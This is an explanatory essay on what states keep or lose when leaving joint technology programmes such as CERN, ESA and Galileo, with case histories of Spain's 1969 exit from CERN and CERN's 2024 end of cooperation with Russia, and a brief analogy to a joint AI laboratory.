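# Leaving multinational technology programmes: Galileo, CERN, ESA and exit rules for a joint AI laboratory

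## What members hold in a joint technology programme, and how they can lose it

States sometimes build expensive technology together, such as particle accelerators and satellites, because none of them wants to pay for it alone. Some people now propose building large AI models this way. The members share the bill for decades, and in that time some leave or are shut out. Those states may keep all, some or none of what they paid for. Spain left CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Britain helped pay for the Galileo navigation satellites but lost access to their encrypted signal when it left the European Union. What a state keeps depends less on how much it paid than on what kind of thing it held and how it left.

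### Three programmes and their owners

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, builds and runs particle accelerators at Geneva. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, along with associates, observers and more than forty non-members with cooperation agreements. CERN spends much of its budget on the accelerators and pays only part of the cost of the experiments, which funding agencies from member and non-member states finance, build and operate.

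The European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites and launchers for its 23 member states. It is separate from the EU and describes itself as an intergovernmental organisation, with different rules from the supranational EU. According to ESA's *Member States Cooperating States*, some EU countries are outside the agency and some of its members are outside the EU. Britain, for example, kept its seat at ESA when it left the EU. The agency has its own legal personality and can own inventions and data, which its members may use free of charge for their own purposes.

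Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, a counterpart to the American GPS, with 28 satellites and a worldwide network of ground stations. ESA designed and developed parts of it, but it belongs to the EU. Under the regulation that governs the EU space programme from 2021 to 2027, the Union owns all assets created under the programme, "tangible and intangible", with a few exceptions such as work that it did not fully finance. The regulation also sets aside about €9 billion over those seven years for Galileo and its companion system EGNOS, which corrects navigation signals for aircraft and other users. Member states contribute to this through the EU budget, but their contributions do not give them full or partial ownership of any satellite.

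CERN membership does not work like a shareholding either. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a state that joins late must make a special contribution towards past capital spending, which reduces what the other members owe. The withdrawal article contains no matching refund for a state that leaves. If the members dissolve the organisation, the states that belong to it at that time share any surplus in proportion to what they have paid in and cover any deficit, so a state that has already left has no part in either. The ESA Convention has the same rule on dissolution and a similar entry payment.

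### Four ways to lose a place

*Withdrawal* is a member's own decision to leave an organisation or one of its programmes. The ESA Convention uses an older word, "denunciation", for leaving the treaty itself. A CERN member gives written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year unless it proposes a later date. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so a state that gave notice in 2027 would remain a member until the end of December 2028, almost two years after a notice given in January but little more than one year after a notice given in December. A member can also leave a single programme, subject to any minimum period that the Council has set, as long as it stays in at least one programme that CERN counts as basic.

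The collaborations that build and run the detectors at CERN have separate withdrawal terms. One memorandum of understanding allows a funding agency to withdraw its support on at least eighteen months' notice. The parties then negotiate "reasonable compensation to the Collaboration", so the departing agency pays those that remain.

Notice periods affect more than budgets, because a departing state keeps its membership and access until its withdrawal takes effect. That gives it a year or more to collect whatever it is entitled to.

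*Exclusion* is the loss of membership or access through somebody else's decision, or through a rule that applies once a state's legal status changes. At CERN and ESA, two-thirds of all the member states can end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations. Exclusion by rule needs no vote on the state concerned. A country that leaves the EU becomes a third country, the EU's term for any non-member state. It can then take part in Galileo again only under an agreement with the Union that gives it no decision-making power and leaves the Union's essential security interests intact.

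*Suspension* takes away a vote, or access, while the formal relationship continues. A CERN member loses its vote in the Council if its arrears exceed its total contributions due for the current and previous years. At ESA the limit is one year's contributions. Either Council can restore the vote, by a two-thirds majority of all members, if the state failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. These arrears rules affect only voting, not access to results or facilities. States and bodies with a status below membership can also be suspended. In March 2022, CERN's Council resolved to suspend the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre at Dubna in Russia.

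A non-member's *cooperation agreement can lapse* if the parties do not renew it when it reaches its end date. CERN's cooperation with Russia ended this way. The rules on expulsion protect only members, so nobody has to show that the non-member broke an obligation.

### What treaty law supplies when the founders wrote nothing

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets general rules for how states make and end treaties. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

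Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no exit clause has no right to leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Founders who leave out an exit clause to avoid an awkward conversation therefore leave their successors with a dispute about whether anyone may lawfully leave.

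Under Article 70, a withdrawing state has no further duty to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. Withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose through carrying out the treaty before that date, so the state still owes its earlier debts and keeps the rights it has already gained.

Deciding what counts as a right already gained is difficult. A licence to use an invention, granted while the state was a member, is a fairly clear case. Ten years of receiving a navigation signal is a much weaker one, since it is hard to see how past access creates a right to future access. Article 70 offers no test for telling such cases apart. The treaty's own terms override it, so founders who care about the answer have to write it into the treaty.

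Expulsion also has something close to a default rule. Under Article 60, when a state commits a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty in relation to that state, but only by unanimous agreement. The article also allows a treaty to set its own rule for breaches, and those of CERN and ESA require the agreement of only two-thirds of the members.

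All of this concerns treaties, but Galileo operates under EU legislation. A former EU member that wants to take part needs a new agreement, even if the Vienna Convention preserves some of its earlier rights.

### Which benefits others can switch off

The benefits of membership in a joint programme fall roughly into six groups. For each group, the useful question is whether the remaining members can physically withhold those benefits from a leaver once relations break down.

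| What the member holds | Can the others cut it off? | What remains some years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published results | No | The same as for any outsider |
| Copied files and know-how | No, though they can forbid some uses | A working copy that grows old |
| Services that need keys or updates | Yes, often remotely | Equipment that no longer does its job |
| Time on a facility | Yes, by refusing entry or machine time | Data already taken home |
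| Industrial contracts | New ones, yes | Skilled staff and factories |
| Votes | Yes | Nothing |

Of everything members hold, published results are the hardest to lose and the least exclusive. CERN's convention requires the organisation to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available, and bars it from work for military requirements. The ESA Convention has a similar requirement for scientific results, once the scientists responsible for an experiment have had first use of them. A former member can still read the papers, but it loses early access to results, and its scientists lose some of the understanding that comes from doing the work.

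A member that leaves a programme keeps the files and know-how it has gained, but it may no longer have the right to use some of them. ESA must communicate inventions and technical data from its contracts to the states taking part in the programme. Once a ministry or a company has the drawings, nobody else can delete them or remove what its engineers have learned. CERN's *General Conditions applicable to Experiments at CERN* (2008) allowed every collaborating institute to use an experiment's data and knowledge for its own scientific, non-military purposes. Proprietary information that a partner had brought in came with a narrower licence, which was irrevocable but covered only work on the experiment. An institute that stopped working on the experiment might still have had such information on its servers, but could lawfully have done very little with it.

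Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) is the clearest case of a benefit that can be cut off. EU Space's *Public Regulated Service (PRS)* describes an encrypted navigation service for government-authorised users, intended for security and defence, and highly resistant to jamming (drowning out the signal) and spoofing (sending a false one). A receiver needs valid cryptographic keys to use the service, so a member that stops getting keys loses the protected signal, even though it keeps its receivers and the satellites still pass overhead. The same satellites also broadcast an open signal, which a former member can still use like anyone else. Its past payments towards the satellites don't physically affect its access to either signal.

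Time on a facility is just as easy to withhold, and owning equipment there may not help a member. Under the 2008 conditions, CERN allocated beam time (hours during which the accelerator feeds particles to an experiment) and central computing, normally free of charge, within the limits of what it had. The institutes kept ownership of the detector equipment they brought to the site, but they had to leave it available to the collaboration until the experiment was complete, so they had no right to take it home before then.

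A member state benefits from industrial contracts through its companies. ESA must prefer industry in its member states to the fullest extent possible and give each state a fair share of the work, taking into account what it pays. When a state leaves, its firms lose that claim to future work. They keep the skills and factories they built up on earlier contracts, though a specialised factory soon loses most of its value without orders.

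Contributing money does not by itself give a state a vote. A non-EU country can contribute to Galileo for years without having a say in decisions. ESA is more flexible, and may give a non-member a vote in its Council on matters that concern only the programme it has joined. A state that has left could in principle return on those terms.

### Where an AI laboratory's products fit

The same sorting can be extended to AI, though this is reasoning by analogy from physics and space.

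A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that a computer adjusts over weeks or months until the model performs well on its training material. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it by training it further. The weights are files that fit on a modest number of disks, even for a large model, so a member can copy them and take them home, as it can with drawings and data. The other members can forbid a former member to use its copy, but they cannot count on being able to delete it.

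A joint AI laboratory differs from CERN and Galileo in what a departing member can take away. A state cannot leave with the accelerator or the satellites, only with what they produced or the knowledge of how to build them. In AI, the most expensive thing the machines produce is a file containing the model's weights. A state that leaves with the weights has a working model, although its own supply of computers limits how much it can use the model, and the laboratory will go on to train better ones.

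*Hosted access* means using a model on someone else's computers without holding its weights. The user sends a question or task over a network and gets back the output. Like the PRS, it is a service that others can switch off, because the operator can close the account at any moment. Two members of the same laboratory, one running its own copy of a model and the other using it through an account, might notice little difference in daily use until one of them left, when the operator could cut off the account but not the copy.

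*Compute* means the chips, data centres and machine time used to train and run AI models. A member's allocation in a shared data centre is much like beam time, and it ends when the host stops scheduling that member's work. Machines on a departing member's own territory are harder to take away, but they may still need spare parts and software from abroad. The treaty may also oblige the departing state to leave them available to the other members, as the institutes at CERN had to do with their detectors.

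*Safety data* means test results, incident reports, known weaknesses and fixes that bear on whether a model is dangerous. It belongs in more than one row of the table. The laboratory may publish some of it. Reports a member has already received are files, so it can keep copies. New findings are closer to a service, because a state receives them only while someone keeps sending them. A state that leaves could have every report up to its last day of membership and still not learn of a flaw that the remaining members found a week later.

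## Spain leaves CERN and returns, 1961–1983

Spain joined CERN in 1961, gave notice in 1968 and rejoined in 1983. It left voluntarily, and CERN had granted it several discounts while it was a member, so the case shows fairly clearly what a state loses by choosing to leave. Spain also tested the exit rules by asking the CERN Council to hold back its notice, then confirming it five months after it was due to take effect.

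### High fees and little to show for them

Franco's government wanted to join CERN mostly for diplomatic reasons. *El Grupo Interuniversitario de Física Teórica (GIFT)*, Gámez Pérez's history of a network of Spanish theorists founded in 1968, dates the first approach to 1954 and describes entry as one of several attempts to end the dictatorship's isolation. CERN admitted no new members until its first accelerators were running. By June 1960, according to CERN's *Spain joins*, only the size of Spain's entry payment, called a special contribution, remained to be settled. Spain paid 2.7 million Swiss francs, less than the normal rule required.

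CERN set annual fees by national income. This was hard on Spain, whose economy was growing fast from a low base and which had very few particle physicists. When the founders negotiated the formula in 1953, Italy and Yugoslavia had proposed income per head instead, but Sweden and Switzerland, both small and rich, opposed it. Spain soon asked for relief, and the Council granted it for 1964 to 1966. These are the fees that Gámez Pérez gives, with the reduction in force each year:

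| Year | Fee (million Swiss francs) | Share of CERN's total | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1961 | 2.82 | 4.01% | none |
| 1962 | 3.28 | 4.04% | none |
| 1963 | 3.11 | 3.27% | none |
| 1964 | 1.80 | 1.62% | 50% |
| 1965 | 2.90 | 2.18% | 35% |
| 1966 | 5.88 | 3.40% | 20% |
| 1967 | 8.41 | 3.38% | 20% |
| 1968 | 9.62 | 3.36% | 20% |

Spain's fee rose more than fivefold between 1964 and 1968, partly because its discount shrank. Even with a 20% discount, Spain paid a larger share than Norway, Denmark or Austria, and about as much as Switzerland.

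In September 1966 the government asked for a further cut of 35% from 1967 onwards. CERN's finance committee rejected the request, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. Spain's negotiator reported that CERN was willing to put a cut of 28% to the Council, which settled on 20%. Aguilar-Benitez (2023), in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*, dates that decision to December 1966. He was a physics student in Madrid at the time and later led the experimental group there.

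The government put Spain's 1968 fee at 185 million pesetas and expected it to rise to 330 million in 1969, 350 million in 1970 and 370 million in 1971. It expected the fee to double in three years mainly because CERN was planning a much larger accelerator.

Spain's CERN fee came out of the budget of the Junta de Energía Nuclear (JEN), the state nuclear board, which also ran the country's own reactor research. By the late 1960s the fee was taking up most of that budget. France, Italy, Britain and several other members had run into the same problem and had moved their CERN fees to other ministries. The JEN wanted Spain to do the same, so that the country could stay in CERN without underfunding the JEN's own laboratories.

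Spain got little for its money. CERN awarded projects and contracts on scientific merit, and Spanish industry won few. In 1967, leaving aside fellows and doctoral students, there was no Spanish research group at CERN and no Spanish physicist who had worked there for four years. Gámez Pérez blames the government, which asked for the first discount to build up Spanish laboratories but then did almost nothing to build them up. Antoni Lloret, who ran the JEN's experimental group from 1966, later compared Spain to a member of a tennis club who never plays because he has not bought a racket (interview in Roqué 2012, *Antoni Lloret Orriols*).

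Membership did train physicists, though. The number of Spanish particle theorists grew tenfold during those years, and the first experimental groups formed in Madrid and Valencia.

### The bid for the 300 GeV accelerator

In 1963 CERN began to plan a third accelerator, about ten times as powerful as its existing 28 GeV machine. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit of particle energy.) Any member could offer a site, and Spain proposed one near Vitoria and one near El Escorial. Both passed CERN's first selection in May 1966. The head of the JEN, the naval officer José María Otero Navascués, preferred El Escorial. He promised in a 1968 speech that protons would run where the bulls were running. He expected the accelerator to bring construction contracts, jobs, and foreign currency from CERN staff living in Spain.

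The finance ministry thought that helping to pay for the machine would cost Spain too much if another country hosted it. In March 1967 the government set up a commission of five ministries, chaired by the ministry of industry with a JEN official as secretary, to decide whether Spain should stay in CERN. In its first report the commission estimated the fee at 170 million pesetas for 1968 and 200 million for 1969, well below the government's other forecast. It added about 100 million for the Spanish laboratories that would make membership useful. It weighed these costs against the benefits of hosting the machine for Spanish science and technology, which it described but did not quantify. It advised the government to stay if Spain won the site and to leave if it did not.

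Neither side in Madrid wanted to make membership depend on winning the site. The finance ministry wanted to leave whatever CERN decided, while the JEN and the ministry of industry wanted to stay regardless. The compromise was also poor tactics, because members were choosing a host for a project that would last for decades and Spain was threatening to leave if it lost. Italy, a rival bidder, used this against Spain. CERN then asked each bidder to sign a statement of intent on financing the machine, but the commission agreed only to a non-binding version, which did not meet the requirement. It is not clear that this cost Spain the site, since nearly every member had a candidate. Aguilar-Benitez says only that El Escorial did not make the short list.

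The failure of Spain's own bid to host the machine explains its withdrawal from CERN better than the eventual choice of Geneva, which Gámez Pérez gives as the reason. Spain had already given notice by the Council meeting of December 1968, when the members were still arguing about the site. Aguilar-Benitez suspects, though, that the failed bid was "probably a risky alibi" for people who wanted to leave anyway.

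Spain could probably also have kept its place at the existing machines without paying for the new one. Under the original 1953 text of CERN's convention, a member had to pay only for the basic programme, which covered the two existing accelerators, their laboratory and some general cooperation. It could not take part in what it had not funded.

In the summer of 1968 Spain asked CERN to halve its fee for five years and announced that it would otherwise leave at the end of the year. Roqué, who has worked in CERN's archives, says that CERN agreed to a 50% reduction. He cites a letter in which the French ambassador in Madrid pointed out that the Spanish government had not mentioned this when it answered questions in parliament about the withdrawal. If Roqué is right, Spain left even though it had been granted the discount it requested, and the finance ministry's wish to leave regardless explains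 the withdrawal better than the size of the fee does.

Otero tried to stop the withdrawal but did not change the cabinet's mind. More than forty years later, Lloret recalled that Otero ran a press campaign through his son, his private secretary and Lloret, and had Lloret sit up all night at Otero's house to write an article for an opposition magazine. Lloret also recalled telling a packed student meeting that CERN membership was worth a general strike, and said the students went on strike the next day. There was plenty of other unrest in Spanish universities that autumn, so his account probably overstates CERN's part in the strike.

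### When Spain left

Histories date different stages of Spain's exit to the end of 1968, the start of 1969 and June 1969. The Council's minutes of June 1969 mention two letters of notice, dated 8 August and 30 October, but give no year. They also record that Spain asked at the Council's 40th session "last year" for the notice to be held in suspense. That session took place in 1968, and Aguilar-Benitez dates the first announcement to that summer, so the letters are from 1968.

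Under Article XII of the 1953 text, then in force, notice given in the first nine months of a year took effect at the end of that year, and notice given in the last three months took effect at the end of the following year. The August letter was therefore early enough for an exit on 31 December 1968, but with the October letter alone, Spain would have remained a member until the end of 1969. The 1968 exit therefore depends on treating the August letter as valid notice, even though Spain had made its withdrawal conditional on not getting a lower fee.

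Spain then asked the Council to suspend the notice while Spain looked for a way to stay. On 2 June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal would take effect from 31 December 1968. The secretariat invited the Council to take note, and CERN gives that December date as the formal date of withdrawal.

For the first five months of 1969, it was unclear whether Spain was a member. Article XII had no provision for suspending a notice. If the other members had insisted that the June letter was a new notice, Spain would have remained a member until the end of 1969 and owed another year's fee, which Madrid had put at 330 million pesetas before any new discount. Instead, Spain had five extra months to decide, apparently at no cost.

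Under the present rule, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after notice is given, so Spain's August letter would not have ended its membership until the end of 1969. The rule came into force in January 1971, but the Council had already recommended it in December 1967, so it was not a response to Spain's departure. The same amendments addressed Spain's complaint about fees. The Council could already lower a member's contribution in special circumstances, and the amended convention counts low income per head as one of them. Spain had been negotiating for reductions that lasted a few years at a time, and the treaty gave such reductions a firmer basis two years after Spain left.

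Yugoslavia, one of the founders, had already left under the old rule. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, it struggled to pay its contributions, warned CERN informally in May 1961 and gave formal notice on 29 September that it would leave at the end of the year. The convention had come into force on 29 September 1954 and barred withdrawal for its first seven years. Notice also had to arrive by 30 September to take effect that year. Yugoslavia therefore had about two days to give notice if it was to avoid paying for 1962, which may be why it warned CERN informally so far ahead. Spain did not have to wait seven years after joining, because the period ran from the start of the convention.

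### Fourteen years outside

Leaving CERN hurt Spain's experimental physicists much more than its theorists. At the end of 1968 the JEN's experimental group had seven members. Lloret resigned in September 1969 and went to Strasbourg, and two of his colleagues, Salomé de Unamuno and Bruno Escoubés, followed him. A fourth, Miguel Tomás, left for a private company. The three who went to Strasbourg told the press that their presence in Spain made no sense now that it had left CERN. The withdrawal was probably not Lloret's only reason for going. He also had a long feud with his superior at the JEN, whom he accused in his resignation letter of making his life impossible.

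In January 1970 the JEN's institute for nuclear studies moved two physicists and most of the measuring equipment from Valencia to Madrid, and kept one group instead of two. The Valencia group continued with fewer people and no money from the institute. A very small group in Santander barely survived.

The Madrid group relied on photographs from bubble chambers. In a bubble chamber, charged particles leave trails of tiny bubbles in a tank of liquid, and cameras record them. Physicists can measure the trails on the film in another country, so the group could study collisions that had taken place at CERN even though Spain was no longer a member. It worked with French laboratories on two of its three lines of research. Without Spanish membership, a group that needed to install its own detector beside an accelerator would have had a harder time.

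The group also needed support from inside CERN, and Aguilar-Benitez and Lloret agree that Lucien Montanet, who led a team there, helped. Aguilar-Benitez says the team's support was of "paramount importance" to the group's survival, while Lloret remembered Montanet as an opportunist playing the good Samaritan to the physicists who had stayed behind. Aguilar-Benitez is the better witness here, since he returned to Madrid in 1972 and worked with Montanet's team, whereas Lloret had already left.

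With that help the Madrid group went beyond measuring other people's film and helped propose an experiment for CERN's two-metre bubble chamber, which a CERN committee approved in 1973. Aguilar-Benitez also lists the European Hybrid Spectrometer, a particle detector that ran at CERN from 1979 to 1989, among Spain's projects. In 1981 the American physicist Samuel Ting invited Spanish physicists to join his experiment in Hamburg and a later one at CERN. Spaniards could therefore still take part in CERN's experiments after withdrawal, but their government had lost its vote and its say over the programme, and they depended on colleagues who were willing to include them.

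Keeping a formal link short of membership might have made this easier. Gámez Pérez cites the Spanish physicist Francisco Ynduráin, who said that the government refused even to remain as an observer, which would have cost nothing. Roqué gives nearly the opposite account, in which Spain considered observer status until June 1969 and CERN seems to have disliked the idea. His account rests on CERN's documents and deserves more weight than a recollection, but either way Spain left without observer status.

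Theorists needed no machines, so they kept working. Their network, the GIFT, held its founding meeting in September 1968, when the withdrawal was already in sight. An official report of 1982 counted about a hundred Spanish PhDs in theoretical physics, up from fifteen a decade earlier, and gave the GIFT much of the credit. Gámez Pérez points out that three of the report's six authors had links to the GIFT, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. An independent count of particle physics publications for 1981 placed Spain in the same band as Canada, Israel and Poland, with between 1% and 4% of the world's output each. Spain had very few particle physicists when it joined CERN. Groups were beginning to appear at the JEN and several universities when it left, and it had a respectable number of theorists by the time it applied to return.

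It is hard to say how much larger the experimental side would have become if Spain had stayed. The government had done little with its membership before 1968, so staying on the same terms might not have helped much. In the mid-1980s, the Spanish groups' largest project was helping to build three big detectors for CERN's next accelerator. Madrid worked on one, Barcelona on another, and Valencia and Santander on the third. Madrid's part began only in 1983, the year Spain returned.

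### The return in 1983

Physicists started the campaign for Spain to rejoin CERN. In 1981 a few of them met in Sigüenza to plan it, and Charles Peyrou, a senior CERN physicist, attended. Aguilar-Benitez gives most of the credit to Juan Antonio Rubio, who had returned from CERN in 1971 to rebuild the Madrid group and kept the idea alive. Spain applied in February 1982.

The financial case for rejoining looked stronger by then. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reported that Spain had left because it could not afford its share of a rising budget. CERN's budget was now due to stay flat after inflation for the next four years, even though it was about to build another large accelerator, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP). Spain could therefore estimate far more confidently than in 1968 what it would owe.

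In June 1982 the Council readmitted Spain and let it pay between 30% and 83% of its normal contribution for six years. Membership took effect in January 1983. This discount was like those of the 1960s but more generous, and Spain secured it before it owed anything.

Under the convention, Spain rejoined as a new member. This required the agreement of every existing member, whereas two-thirds of them can expel a state. Spain also had to make a second special contribution, for which Aguilar-Benitez gives no figure. It had paid about 40 million Swiss francs in fees and entry payment between 1961 and 1968, and the convention has no rule that credits a returning state for its earlier payments. The Council could allow for them informally, because it sets the special contribution by a two-thirds vote.

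This time the government also paid for physics at home. Spain created a special programme for particle physics in the same year, according to CERN's *Spain rejoins*, or in 1984, according to Aguilar-Benitez. The programme brought in outside referees to judge proposals, created three university chairs and set up Spain's first computer network for research. The JEN had been asking for a similar programme in the 1960s, when the government saw CERN mainly as an expense. By 2023 Spaniards made up about 6% of CERN's staff and Spain paid just over 7% of the members' contributions.

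After rejoining, Spain again had trouble paying its fees on time. It fell behind in 1992 and 1993, and in 1994 the Council agreed to cut its fees by an average of 23% over five years, with Spain paying the money back between 1996 and 1999. It fell behind again in 2011 and 2012, and in November 2012 CERN's director-general said that Spain owed 137 million Swiss francs. "Spain is not the most reliable partner", Aguilar-Benitez concludes about his own country. The Council could have treated these arrears as a failure to meet obligations and voted on expulsion, but Spain remained a member. Much as in the 1960s, CERN preferred to accept late payments rather than lose Spain.

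### What CERN's rules ask of a member that leaves

CERN's convention covers joining in much more detail than leaving. When a state joins a programme late, the other participants' fees for the current year fall, and they are refunded anything they have overpaid. The withdrawal article sets only a date and does not mention any right to keep using the accelerators.

The rules for leaving a single programme are more detailed. If the Council sets a minimum period of participation, it must also set a spending limit for that period, and it can later change either only if no participating state votes against. The other states therefore cannot raise the limit if a member that has committed itself for several years votes against the increase. Spain's finance ministry had no such assurance in 1967, when it was considering a large project with no agreed site or funding.

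Expulsion requires a two-thirds vote but otherwise has the fewest conditions of any exit route. Article XIII requires no notice period, warning or hearing, and it does not distinguish between a late payment and a serious breach. In principle, a state can lose its membership much faster by expulsion than by resigning.

The CERN Convention also does not protect acquired rights, which are rights that a state gains as a member and keeps after leaving, whereas the ESA Convention has a clause on them. Spain hardly needed such a clause, because CERN published its results and colleagues passed on the film that Spanish physicists wanted to measure. The lack of a clause would have mattered more if CERN had held valuable secrets or licensed its inventions.

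A departing state may also have trouble finding a court to hear its dispute with CERN. Article XI sends disputes between "Member States" to the International Court of Justice if the Council cannot settle them. That wording does not obviously cover a dispute over money between CERN and a state that has already left.

### Who pays the pensions

The cost of staff pensions is the largest sum that could be in dispute. CERN runs its own pension fund and health insurance, and employees who earned their benefits while a state was a member may draw them for decades after it leaves. CERN began examining the guarantee of these payments in 1976, seven years after Spain confirmed its exit.

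According to the CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal*, the Council promised in 1986 to guarantee pension benefits until the last beneficiary's rights expire, and in 1996 it ordered a study of how the withdrawal of one or more members would affect the fund. That work led to a paper by CERN's management on the obligations of member states that withdraw, which was on the Council's agenda on 13 December 2012, according to CERN's *Session Program* (2012). The paper need not have been connected to the director-general's remark about Spain's debt a month earlier, since the study dated back to 1996.

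The staff association puts the liability at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance. It argues that under the convention the members' contributions must cover all of CERN's liabilities, including these. If a departing state had to pay its share of these liabilities on leaving, a country that made 7.26% of members' contributions, as Spain did in 2023, would owe about 726 million francs, or more than eight years of its normal contributions. This is only an illustration, since the convention has no formula for such a payment.

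It is unclear whether a state that leaves CERN owes anything for staff pensions. The staff association has an interest in keeping as many governments as possible responsible for them, but no article of the convention makes a former member pay. The closest rule suggests that a former member owes nothing, since if CERN dissolves with a deficit, the states that are still members at the time must cover it. A former member could argue that it paid its full contribution every year and that the others should have set contributions high enough. The remaining members could respond that the state benefited from work whose full cost had not yet come due. Both arguments are reasonable, and the founders could have settled the question in 1953 by adding a sentence to the convention on what a departing member owes.

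The employees are in a stronger position than the states. The staff association concludes from rulings of the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal that health cover after retirement is an acquired right of staff. In December 2022 the Council accepted the principle and guaranteed health benefits, as it had already done with pensions. If a member leaves and pays nothing towards them, the guarantee still stands and the remaining members have to cover the cost.

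## CERN ends its agreements with Russia and Belarus

CERN's member states ended Russia's participation in November 2024, after 57 years of formal cooperation, because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Unlike Spain, Russia did not choose to leave, and it had no vote on the decision because it had never been a member. It had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, and had supplied parts and people for the detectors that record the LHC's collisions.

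### What Russia contributed

CERN and the Soviet Union first formalised their cooperation in 1967, and an agreement with the Russian Federation followed in 1993, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). CERN and Russia signed a new agreement in April 2019. Dubnapress' *Особый документ «индивидуального кроя»* reported that Grigory Trubnikov, then Russia's first deputy science minister, led the Russian delegation and described the agreement as tailor-made. Belarus had had a separate agreement with CERN since 1994.

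Russia was also an observer at the CERN Council, so it could attend meetings but not vote. CERN had granted it this status for its contributions to building the LHC, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*.

Some of those contributions were money, under a protocol from the 1990s, and others were equipment. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy's Second World War stocks were melted down for CMS, one of the four big LHC detectors. The brass, which reached CERN in 2002 and 2003, was used in a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles. Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN. Russian institutes also helped design, build and run ATLAS, another of the four detectors.

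### From suspension to notice, 2022–2023

On 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion, CERN (2022) suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. The Council noted that CERN's convention bars military work and that all 23 member states had just voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion. On 25 March the Council suspended joint committees and events, and stopped giving new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes the contracts of association that visiting researchers need to work at CERN. Scientists who already had contracts could continue. By then CERN's management had also halted exchanges of money, materials and staff with both countries.

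The Council considered suspending the cooperation agreements themselves, but put off the decision until June to study the consequences. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) gives the terms of the Russian agreement. The agreement ran for five years and then renewed for another five, unless either side gave written notice at least six months before the renewal date. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement on the renewal date, more than two years away, and said it would keep watching the situation.

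Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said this left "the door ajar" for future collaboration, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*. Waiting also simplified the legal position. The notice clause let CERN leave without giving a reason, whereas it can expel a full member only for failing to meet its obligations. To end the agreement mid-term, CERN would probably have needed a ground such as a breach, and Russia's mission in Geneva maintained that its scientists were fulfilling all their obligations.

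Because the agreements renewed automatically, the Council had to vote to end them. It postponed the vote from October 2023 to 15 December, twelve days before the deadline for giving notice to Belarus. According to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relies largely on anonymous sources, 17 members voted in a secret ballot to end cooperation, and Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The majority may have been narrow, although the article calls it overwhelming. The June 2022 resolution on Russia needed the votes of two-thirds of all member states, or 16 of 23. If the same rule applied in December, two more abstentions would have defeated the motion, and the Belarusian agreement would have renewed until 2029 unless the Council met again before the deadline.

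CERN had imposed sanctions on a country only once before, in 1992, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia after a UN Security Council resolution. In 2022 there was no such resolution, and critics objected that CERN was now making political judgements of its own. Science4Peace, a group of scientists who oppose scientific sanctions, asked whether countries would still invest in international projects if they could be excluded later. The worry is reasonable, but the risk was not new, since Russia had signed an agreement in 2019 that either side could end after five years with six months' notice. In 2023 CERN showed that it was willing to use that clause against a large contributor.

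### How many scientists were affected

The published counts cover different groups. The first figure below comes from Physics Today, the two for 2023 from The Geneva Observer, and the last two from The Moscow Times' *Some 500 scientists to be impacted* (2024) and The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

| Date | Scientists | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
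| Before the invasion | about 1,000 | Institutes in Russia, including several hundred people from the Dubna institute |
| August 2023 | about 850 | Russian and Belarusian scientists |
| December 2023 | about 500 | Russian and Belarusian scientists |
| September 2024 | under 500 | Russian institutes |
| November 2024 | under 350 | Russian institutes |

Only part of the fall from 1,000 to 350 came from CERN turning people away. The first figure includes staff of the international institute at Dubna, which kept its agreement. CERN had also stopped admitting new people from Russian institutes in March 2022, so nobody replaced those who left for ordinary reasons. About 90 scientists found posts at institutes elsewhere and could stay. The end of the Belarusian agreement in June 2024 reportedly cut off only about 15 people.

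The Council's decision applied to scientists according to their employer, not their nationality. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could continue working at CERN as before. According to CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation*, the contracts of anyone still at a Russian institute would end automatically on 30 November 2024, and they had to hand back their legitimation cards, which serve as Swiss residence permits. Those who changed institute in time could keep their contracts without a break.

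Colleagues spent more than two years helping people to do this. They gave priority to scientists who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government, and to those CERN needed to run the accelerator and experiments. In August 2023 CERN's management told the Council that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" for the LHC. The long run-up to November 2024 also gave CERN time to keep some of these people and train replacements for others.

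Most scientists still at Russian institutes in November 2024 did not live in Geneva, so losing access to data probably mattered more to them than losing access to the site.

Some of the Russian physicists who lived near CERN went home. In February 2026 Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said a jobs programme for physicists returning from CERN would start that year. He told RIA Novosti, in *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026), that many had already come back and could work on Russia's own large facilities, but he gave no figure.

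### Equipment and unpaid bills

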